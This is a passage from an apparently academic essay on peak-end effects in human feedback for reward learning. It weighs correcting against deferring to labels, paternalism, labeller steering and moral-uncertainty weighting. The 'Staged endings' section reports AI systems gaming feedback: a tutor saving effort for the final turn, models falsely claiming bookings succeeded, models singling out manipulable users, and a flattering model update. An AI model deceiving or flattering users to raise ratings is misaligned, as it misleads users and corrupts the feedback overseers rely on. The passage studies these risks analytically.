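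One could reply that Broome was talking about what a person would rather do without, not how she rates an episode afterwards. Someone may give a weekend and a week the same rating and still want the week. On that reading, deferring to people about enjoyment means following their choices about how long a pleasure should last, which solves the holiday problem. But then the learner isn't maximising a peak-end average. It would also need a zero point between discomfort and enjoyment, which comparisons that follow the peak-end rule can't supply.

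### Asking before and asking after

Asking the patient may not settle what the surgeon should do, as Kahneman and colleagues explain in their 1993 paper on the cold-water experiment. They think it safe to assume that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain if its only purpose was to improve a future memory. But their results suggest that patients who had been through both versions of the procedure would generally choose to repeat the longer one. We usually regard a choice based on experience as better informed than one based on a description, but we can trace this experienced choice to what they regard as a faulty way of evaluating episodes. They leave open which preference should have authority.

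They predicted the refusal without asking anyone, but the prediction is plausible. Shardlow and colleagues' participants, too, were less willing to accept extra pain for the sake of their memories when the treatment was still to come. And none of the patients in the colonoscopy trial could have chosen from experience of both versions, because each had only one.

Experience is a better guide than a description to how intense a pain is. Reading "water at 14 °C" doesn't tell anyone how much it hurts. But a description conveys length perfectly well, and part of the puzzle comes from treating experience as the better source of knowledge about everything. A patient who chooses from a description may underestimate how much a bad ending will affect her memory, and one who chooses from experience may not consider the extra minute, so neither choice can simply be treated as the informed one.

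A philosopher's blog post, *Preferring more pain to less* (2013), describes two friends who have the same procedure. One doctor asks for permission to prolong the pain and his patient refuses, while the other prolongs it without asking. The second patient remembers less pain than her friend does, and her friend envies her. On their deathbeds, both would wrongly say that the friend who refused had suffered more. The post compares this with someone whose loved ones pretend to be fond of him but secretly ridicule him. His life is worse than he believes, although he never finds out. Whether a mistake about past pain is similar depends on what makes pain bad, which the post doesn't settle. If pain is bad because of how it feels at the time, the friend who refused was better off.

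Consent also gives permission, whatever it reveals about a patient's preferences. A surgeon who prolongs a patient's pain without asking does something to her body that she didn't agree to, even if she would be glad of it later. A patient who has had both versions and asks for the longer one gives permission only for her own next procedure. But designers of reward learners often train one reward function on labels from many people and then apply it to others. If the pooled labels favour longer endings, an agent that defers to them will add those endings even for patients who would have refused.

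### Which treatment is paternalistic

Acting *paternalistically* means overriding a person's wishes, or acting without finding out what they are, in the belief that this is better for her. Correcting labels for peak-end effects seems to fit this definition. If a patient reports that the longer of two procedures was better, the system gives her the shorter one because it treats her report as an error.

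How paternalistic it is to correct a patient's label depends on what she was doing when she gave it. A rating of 4 out of 10 describes how bad a procedure was. If a designer concludes that the rating left out the procedure's length, and plans the next one accordingly, he hasn't refused her anything. But when she says which of two procedures she would go through again, she is expressing a wish, and giving her the other one overrides it. If the label is a physician's rating of the patient's procedure, a designer who corrects it to spare the patient pain overrides the physician for someone else's benefit, which isn't paternalism towards either of them.

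Deferring to a person's later judgment can be paternalistic too. Midway through a painful procedure, a patient wants the pain to stop. A surgeon who carries on without asking, because the patient will thank her later, acts against the patient's present wishes for the patient's own good. Parents who make a child finish piano practice reason the same way. The surgeon may still be right to continue, but she can't defend herself by saying she only did what the patient wanted, since the patient wanted different things at different times.

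So both correcting and deferring systems can be accused of acting against a person's own judgment. When the two would act differently, a correcting system goes against what the person will say afterwards, and a deferring system may go against what she says before or during the episode. Telling her what the system will do and letting her refuse removes most of the objection in both cases, but this is practical only when she can understand the choice and has time to make it.

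### Purified preferences

Some defenders of correction deny that it overrides anybody. They say the patient really prefers less pain, an error in her memory keeps her from choosing it, and the system only gives her what she would have chosen without that error. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this kind of reasoning "preference purification" and find it throughout behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent. An economist who purifies preferences treats a person's choices as the product of consistent underlying preferences and psychological errors, then tries to remove the errors.

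They object that psychology gives us no reason to believe in underlying consistent preferences. A customer might pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. An economist may say that one of these choices is an error. But even with perfect powers of reasoning and all the relevant facts, the customer might still feel more like cake when the cake is in front of him, and that wouldn't be a mistake in logic. The economist has assumed, without evidence, that a consistent chooser exists inside the real one.

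The objection applies to a designer who says that the patient "really" wants to minimise her total discomfort. If she remembered the whole procedure and paid attention to its length, she would probably care about length, but not necessarily in exact proportion, so that two minutes at a discomfort of 4 counted the same as one minute at 8. She may have no settled view about that until somebody asks. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often build their preferences while answering a question, and build them differently for different questions. For example, the same person may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one she turned down. Ariely and Loewenstein's listeners similarly gave length more weight in choices than in ratings. If the patient constructs her preference as she labels, a correcting system has no earlier preference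 to restore. A deferring system has a similar problem, because it follows an answer that depended partly on how the designer worded the question.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to judge welfare without assuming an inner rational agent. It uses a person's choices under all the conditions that might affect her, such as the order of the options or when she decides. Roughly, one option counts as better for her than another if she never picks the other under any conditions when both are available. If her choice changes with the conditions, the method doesn't rank the options. The method involves no claim about what she would choose if her psychology were different.

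A patient who picks the longer procedure from experience and the shorter one from a chart hasn't ranked them in this sense, so the surgeon can't use the method to choose between them. Bernheim and Rangel do allow an economist to discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options. They give the example of an American in London who steps in front of a car because he looked the wrong way, which doesn't show that he wanted to be hit.

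In the cold-water experiment, this would exclude students who chose the longer trial because they believed its water never got as cold. It wouldn't obviously exclude students who knew which trial was longer but didn't use that knowledge. To discard their choices too, someone would have to say that failing to use a fact is the same as getting it wrong. A critic of purification would reply that people are entitled to decide which facts matter to them.

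The critique doesn't apply to every argument for correcting labels. When Kahneman evaluates decisions by a substantive criterion such as the felt quality of their outcomes, he isn't relying on the person's preferences, purified or not. Broome doesn't appeal to preferences either when he claims that pain is bad in itself. A designer who takes this line accepts the charge of paternalism but doesn't have to invent a preference for the patient. He can admit that she may have no hidden wish to minimize her total discomfort and still spare her the extra minute.

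### Russell on uncertain machines

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell restates three principles for machines that he proposed in his book *Human Compatible* (2019): the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The principles don't specify which preference the machine should realise when a person's behaviour before and after an episode indicates conflicting preferences.

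In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell says that machines must interpret behaviour in light of human limitations. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, and a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to infer that he wanted to lose. Peak-end labels look similar if the labeller tried and failed to report total discomfort. But everyone knows that a Go player is trying to win, while the labeller's goal is in dispute.

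Russell partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour can't reveal preferences without further assumptions. He would assume only "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. If a chess player always resigns when he could checkmate in one move, we can't say he wants to win. This assumption favours correcting the patient's judgment when one procedure is obviously less painful. If she sees 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 drawn side by side, she will probably pick the first, and a machine that assumes people make obvious choices would learn that she prefers the shorter procedure. It would learn much less about her preference between 8-5-2 and 2-2-8, because neither is the obvious choice.

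Russell points out that a machine uncertain about the objective will ask permission and let people switch it off, whereas one convinced it knows the objective has no reason to ask. An uncertain agent in the surgeon's position would ask before adding a minute of pain, which is better than adding it in secret. But the patient's answer will depend on whether the agent asks before the procedure, at its worst moment or the next day, so the designer still has to decide when it should ask. Russell also notes that people don't fully know their own preferences. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, and can't say which group he belongs to. A patient who has never compared two endings is in a similar position.

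### Staged endings

A deferring system earns reward for an episode's best moment and its last one, so it has an incentive to put its effort there. Suppose an AI tutor has 20 units of effort to divide among the ten turns of a lesson, and the quality of each turn is the square root of the effort put into it. The table compares three ways to divide the effort.

| How the tutor spends its effort | Sum of quality | Peak-end average |
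|---|---|---|
| Equally on all ten turns | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Half on one early turn, half on the last | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| All on the last turn | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A tutor that corrects for peak-end effects spreads its effort evenly across the lesson. A tutor that defers to the labels does nothing useful for nine turns and then gives an excellent final one, because a single turn can be both the peak and the end. Its lesson scores more than three times as high as the steady one but has less than a third of the total quality.

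Improving an ending isn't wrong in itself. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend special gentleness at the end of an unpleasant procedure, and no patient would object if the doctor could do this without making the rest of it worse. It becomes a problem when improving the ending takes resources from the middle or hides what happened there. Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday planner that concentrates its budget on a few key moments. A traveller might be delighted with one unforgettable dinner and cheap lodgings, or she might have preferred to sleep properly for a week.

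A system can also raise its score by changing the person who gives it. Russell argues that social media algorithms, which are designed to maximise clicks, learn to shift users' preferences towards extremes because this makes their clicks easier to predict, and predictable users are easier to please. A deferring learner could similarly learn that a compliment or a confident summary in the last turn raises the rating more easily than better help earlier on.

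Experiments have confirmed that training on user feedback can produce such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In a booking task, models learned to claim that a booking had gone through when it hadn't, since a user who hears good news at the end gives a good rating. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, models learned to identify them and treat the others normally. Because the users were simulated, the results show what the incentive can produce but not how often this happens with people. A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

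None of this is direct evidence that a system has learned to exploit the peak-end rule. The false booking confirmations worked by misleading users about the facts, and flattery can raise a rating at any point in a conversation. To detect a staged ending, an evaluator would have to compare users' ratings during the interaction with their ratings afterwards, and check whether training widened the gap. Designers who write the peak-end rule into an objective, as Shi and DiFranzo did with their scheduler for AI workflows, have particular reason to make that comparison.

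*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should be aligned with the standards of its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than with preferences, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those standards. We judge nurses and tutors in this way. A nurse who keeps a patient in pain so that the patient will rate her better on a questionnaire has broken a rule of her profession, and we can see that without deciding how to add up moments of discomfort. The same is true of a tutor who makes little effort until the last five minutes of a lesson.

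Role standards deal well with secret pain and neglected middles, because nearly everyone would reject both in advance. They give less guidance when an honest agent has to choose between two acceptable plans, such as a steady holiday and one with a high point and a good last day. People also judge past episodes when they decide whether a standard is working, and they may judge those by their peaks and ends. A hospital that reviewed its rules on painful procedures using only satisfaction surveys could approve the longer ending after all. It would do better to check minute-by-minute pain records as well, and to let each patient decide, before sedation, how her procedure should end.

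## Courses between correcting and deferring

The designer of a reward learner doesn't have to choose between always correcting peak-end effects and always deferring to them. Similarly, a hospital can let each patient choose in advance how her procedure will end without deciding whether peak-end judgments are mistakes in general. The designer can ask labellers a different question, show them what their choice involves and let them reconsider, or have the agent give some weight to both aggregation rules. Each of these options rests on an assumption that some people will reject.

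### Asking a different question

Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. A reward learner already has a record of the length, so it only needs to ask for the average. If the patient whose pain ratings were 2-5-8 accurately reports an average of 5, multiplying by three moments gives a total of 15. For 2-5-8-4, an average of 4.75 over four moments gives 19, so the shorter procedure involves less total pain.

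This works only if people can report an average. If the patient answers with the peak-end average instead, she will say 8 for the shorter procedure and 6 for the longer one, and multiplying each rating by the procedure's length gives 24 for both. The learner would no longer favour the longer procedure, but it wouldn't penalise the extra moment of pain either. Scharbert and colleagues' participants showed little sign of peak-end effects when they estimated their average happiness over a month, but people may be less accurate about twenty minutes of pain. A rating scale with a marked neutral point would also give a correcting learner the zero point that comparisons can't supply.

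A designer could also draw the two episodes as profiles, side by side, because people who compare profiles this way nearly always choose the one with less pain. Bewley and Lecue distinguish static displays, such as line plots, from videos, which take time to watch and so become experiences themselves. They don't report testing whether looping their videos changed anyone's labels.

Drawing a profile requires ratings of moments within the episode, and collecting them is a lot of work. Asking mainly about key moments, as *PREFAB* does, would reduce the work, but a correcting learner also needs ratings of the quiet stretches in between, because it has to include them in its sum.

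Both methods assume that labellers already care about duration and only need a prompt to take it into account.

### Steering labellers towards a rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether changing the labelling process can make people's preferences fit a chosen model. Participants learned a game in which they drive a van across a grid. They lose one point for each move, or two on brick, and 50 for hitting a sheep. They gain one point for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

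The researchers randomly assigned some people to an ordinary version of the task and steered others towards either partial return or regret, which also takes into account how good a position the van ends up in. They tried three kinds of steering:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number.
- They taught people to calculate the quantity, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked them to choose by it.
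- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how often people's labels agreed with each rule, first without steering and then with it. One row comes from a follow-up in which people learned a rule in the van game and then labelled paths in a spaceship game.

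| Steering | People in each group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, labelling in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people partial return or teaching them about it raised their labels' agreement with it by more than 20 percentage points, and rewording the question raised that agreement by about 10. Rewording had no effect on agreement with regret, which already matched people's unprompted labels better than partial return did.

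These effect sizes are rough. The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests treat each of a person's 50 or so labels as a separate observation. The researchers also discarded data from 33 of the 60 people in the rewording experiment because they had misunderstood the task or not paid attention. The experiments show that presentation can change how people combine steps, but not that it can weaken peak-end effects. The researchers never tried to steer anyone towards or away from the peak-end rule, and a path of three moves has hardly any middle to neglect.

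Displaying the quantity requires knowing the true rewards, which a reward learner is supposed to find out, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat that experiment as a proof of concept. But when people label their own experiences, a designer could approximate the quantity. If the patient rated her discomfort every minute, the screen could show her the total of her ratings.

Labels that fit the model better don't guarantee a better reward function. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow partial return and then fitted a partial-return model to their labels, the learned rewards led to good behaviour less often than rewards learned from ordinary labels. They attribute this to the limits of what such comparisons can identify. A designer who trains labellers to add up discomfort would likewise have to find the zero point some other way if the two episodes in each pair were the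 same length.

### Revealing a preference or instilling one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't aim to change anyone's reward function, only how people turn it into preferences. That is a fair description of their experiments, because they taught everyone the same points for each move. But two people can agree about how bad every moment of a procedure was and still disagree about whether to add the moments up or judge by the peak and the end. Steering how people combine the moments then changes what they disagree about, even if it leaves the value of each moment alone.

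The results give two reasons to doubt that steering reveals what people valued all along. Displays and training led people to follow either of two competing rules more often, so we can't infer from such an increase which rule they held beforehand. People also followed rules they didn't fully accept. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, although both groups had followed their rule in about 75% of their labels. In the spaceship game, people trained on partial return followed it in 86% of labels and rated it 4.8, while those trained on regret followed it in only 73% and rated it 6.6. People probably followed partial return more closely because it was easier to calculate.

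A designer who trains labellers to add up discomfort will probably get labels that reflect total discomfort, whatever the labellers think of that rule. The training can still be useful if he has already decided, for other reasons, that the total is what matters. It would correct for peak-end effects before the labellers give their labels, so he wouldn't have to rely on a possibly wrong model of how those effects shape labels. But he couldn't cite the labels as evidence that people want experiences judged by total discomfort.

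Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several datasets, each with labels that follow a different rule. A learner can infer from partial-return labels that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret labels that buying the ticket was a poor decision. Similarly, a hospital could ask some patients which of two procedures involved more pain in total and others which one they would rather remember. A learner would get evidence about both quantities without treating either answer as definitive.

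### Telling labellers about the conflict

When a patient says she would rather repeat 2-5-8-4 than 2-5-8, the system could point out that the longer procedure includes all the discomfort of the shorter one plus another moment at 4, and ask whether she wants to keep her choice. Unlike training, this gives her a fact without telling her how to use it. This assumes that her answer after considering the fact is better evidence of what she values than her original label.

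Nobody seems to have run this test on peak-end judgments. If the patient switches to the shorter procedure, she had probably overlooked something she cares about, and the designer has a reason to correct her similar labels.

If she keeps her choice because she enjoyed the relief or wants a less upsetting memory, her reason is more informative than the choice. The system can test that reason by offering ten extra moments at 4 instead of one. Someone who values only the peak-end average won't mind, but someone who accepts a little pain for a better memory should refuse, because the other nine moments add pain without improving the memory. If she refuses, the designer would need an objective that includes both the pain and the memory.

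A patient who keeps her choice but can't say why is harder to interpret. She may value gentle endings for their own sake, or she may just not want to contradict herself. If her answer changes with the wording of the reminder, she may not have a settled preference.

Some patients will switch by chance. Someone who picks the longer procedure in 88% of comparisons will pick the shorter one 12% of the time if the system repeats the question. A control group should therefore answer twice without a reminder. Patients may also take a reminder about extra discomfort as a hint about the right answer. To check for this, the system could tell another group that the shorter procedure ends at its worst moment. If each reminder moves patients towards the option it favours, the test is measuring the effect of the reminders.

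Even if a patient ignores such hints, other influences affect how she weighs the experiencing self against the remembering self. She is comfortable when she answers, the pain is over, and she still has to live with the memory, all of which favour the remembering self. The reminder describes the procedures by their totals, which favours the experiencing self. There is no reason to expect these influences to cancel out. Shardlow and colleagues' participants were much more willing to accept forgotten pain when they imagined it as past, so the patient's answer may depend on when the system asks.

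The test is still useful despite this objection. If the two selves are one person with conflicting interests, she doesn't need a neutral judge, but she should consider the choice from more than one position. A designer could ask her after one procedure and again before the next, and defer only if she gives the same answer both times. Some patients will change their answer, and the test gives the designer no guidance for them.

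Another reason to let the patient decide doesn't depend on her judgment being reliable. Kahneman and colleagues think their findings undermine the claim that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the risk that people with coercive power will abuse that power are sounder reasons to leave people alone. This argument applies only to the patient's choice about her own next procedure.

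### Giving weight to both rules

An agent sometimes has to act before anyone has settled which rule is right. Suppose the designer assigns probability $p$ to the sum and $1-p$ to the peak-end average. After three steps with discomfort 2, 5 and 8, the agent can stop, which leaves the total at 15 and the peak-end average at 8, or it can add a step with discomfort 4, which raises the total to 19 and lowers the peak-end average to 6.

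The designer also needs an exchange rate between the two rules. Let $k$ be the number of units of total discomfort that are as bad as one unit of peak-end discomfort. The expected badness of each option is then

$$\text{stop: } 15p + 8k(1-p), \qquad \text{add a step: } 19p + 6k(1-p).$$

The extra step costs $4p$ and saves $2k(1-p)$, so the agent should add it only if

$$k(1-p) > 2p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{k}{k+2}.$$

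With $k = 1$, the agent adds the step only if $p$ is below one third. With $k = 3$, it does so whenever $p$ is below 0.6.

Philosophers call this approach *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) presents it as a way for an AI system to act when it is uncertain which moral theory is right. The system scores the available actions under each theory and weights each score by its degree of belief in that theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can do this if its reward is the sum of these weighted scores.

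In the patient's case, the mixed objective avoids some of the stranger results of deferring. Unless $p$ is zero, the agent never adds more than one step at 4, since a second step adds another $4p$ to the objective without reducing peak-end discomfort. The objective also counts every additional moment at 8. Dividing it by $p$ shows why, since the agent is minimising total discomfort plus $k(1-p)/p$ times peak-end discomfort. This is the same objective as for the patient whose memories cause her further suffering, with $k(1-p)/p$ in place of $M$. But while researchers could try to measure how much a patient suffers from her memories, they could not determine $k$ by measuring her suffering.

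*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* warns that the weighted sum depends on the scale of each theory's scores. If one theory's scores are in units a million times smaller than another's, its numbers will be far larger and it will get undue weight. Here, total discomfort is an intensity multiplied by time and peak-end discomfort is only an intensity, so the two can't be compared directly, much as a distance can't be compared with a speed. The table shows four ways to choose $k$, none of them obviously wrong.

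| How the designer sets $k$ | $k$ | Add the step if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Use the numbers as they are | 1 | 0.33 |
| Give both rules equal stakes in the choice between stopping and adding one step | 2 | 0.50 |
| Make three moments of steady discomfort equally bad under both rules | 3 | 0.60 |
| Give both rules equal stakes when the agent can add up to ten steps | 20 | 0.91 |

The two "equal stakes" methods differ only in whether the agent could also add more steps. Adding ten steps is worse than adding one according to the sum, and no better according to the peak-end average, so the agent should never add ten. Yet if $p$ is 0.7, having that option changes the decision from stopping at once to adding one step. To rule this out, a designer has to specify how much extra pain a better ending is worth, which is a value judgment. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* allows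 that some theories may have no common scale.

A designer can avoid choosing $k$ by putting one rule first. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders rank moral theories so that a higher-ranked theory always takes priority. In its running example, stealing insulin is best under a utilitarian theory and waiting is best under an absolute one, so no plan is best under both. In the patient's case, an agent that puts the sum first stops after 2-5-8. If it can choose the order of the moments, it picks 8-5-2 instead because the total is the same and the ending is milder. An agent that puts the peak-end average first adds exactly one step. This approach is simple, but it assumes that the smallest improvement under the first rule outweighs any improvement under the second.

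Giving weight to both rules doesn't remove the incentive to stage an ending. The AI tutor, for example, can spread its effort evenly over ten turns or save it all for the last one. With $p$ at one half, the even lesson scores higher only if $k$ is below about 3.2.

More ordinary labels won't help the designer estimate $p$, since both rules can fit them equally well. Asking patients to reconsider might help, if he is willing to treat their considered answers as decisive. With $k = 1$ and $p = 1/3$, stopping and adding a step both have an expected badness of 10.33. If the agent could find out which rule was right before acting, the expected badness would fall to 9, so asking the patient would be worthwhile if the question caused her less than 1.33 units of discomfort. With $p = 0.95$, the answer would lower the expected badness by only 0.1, and the agent might as well stop without asking.

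### Different labels, different reasons

A designer can also use different values of $p$ for different kinds of label. When patients label their own pain, the extra minute hurts whether or not they remember it, which favours the sum. When people label their own enjoyment, Broome's asymmetry between pain and pleasure supports giving more weight to their view of a good ending. When people label a performance they have watched, $p$ should depend on the purpose of the task.

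Safety-critical events need more care because both correcting and deferring can go wrong. If a designer treats the weight of a crash in the labels as an exaggeration and reduces it, the car could take too many risks. If the designer defers to the peak-end average, a second crash may add no penalty. The objective should give every crash its full weight.

| Kind of label | What weighs most | What evidence would change this |
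|---|---|---|
| Own pain | Every additional moment hurts, even if the patient forgets it. | Patients who know the totals still choose the gentler ending, both before and after a procedure, or bad memories turn out to cause more suffering than the extra pain. |
| Own enjoyment | People may give up some enjoyment for an ending they like better. | People rate a short and a long holiday equally but consistently choose the long one, or regret the dull middle when they see their own ratings of it. |
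| Watched performance | The task determines whether steady quality or a good finish matters. | Labels disagree with a score that everyone accepts, or experts who can replay everything still judge mainly by the finish. |
| Safety-critical events | Each event does harm, including repeated ones. | Labellers respond to how alarming a moment looks and not to the harm or risk involved, or a repeated event does no further harm. |
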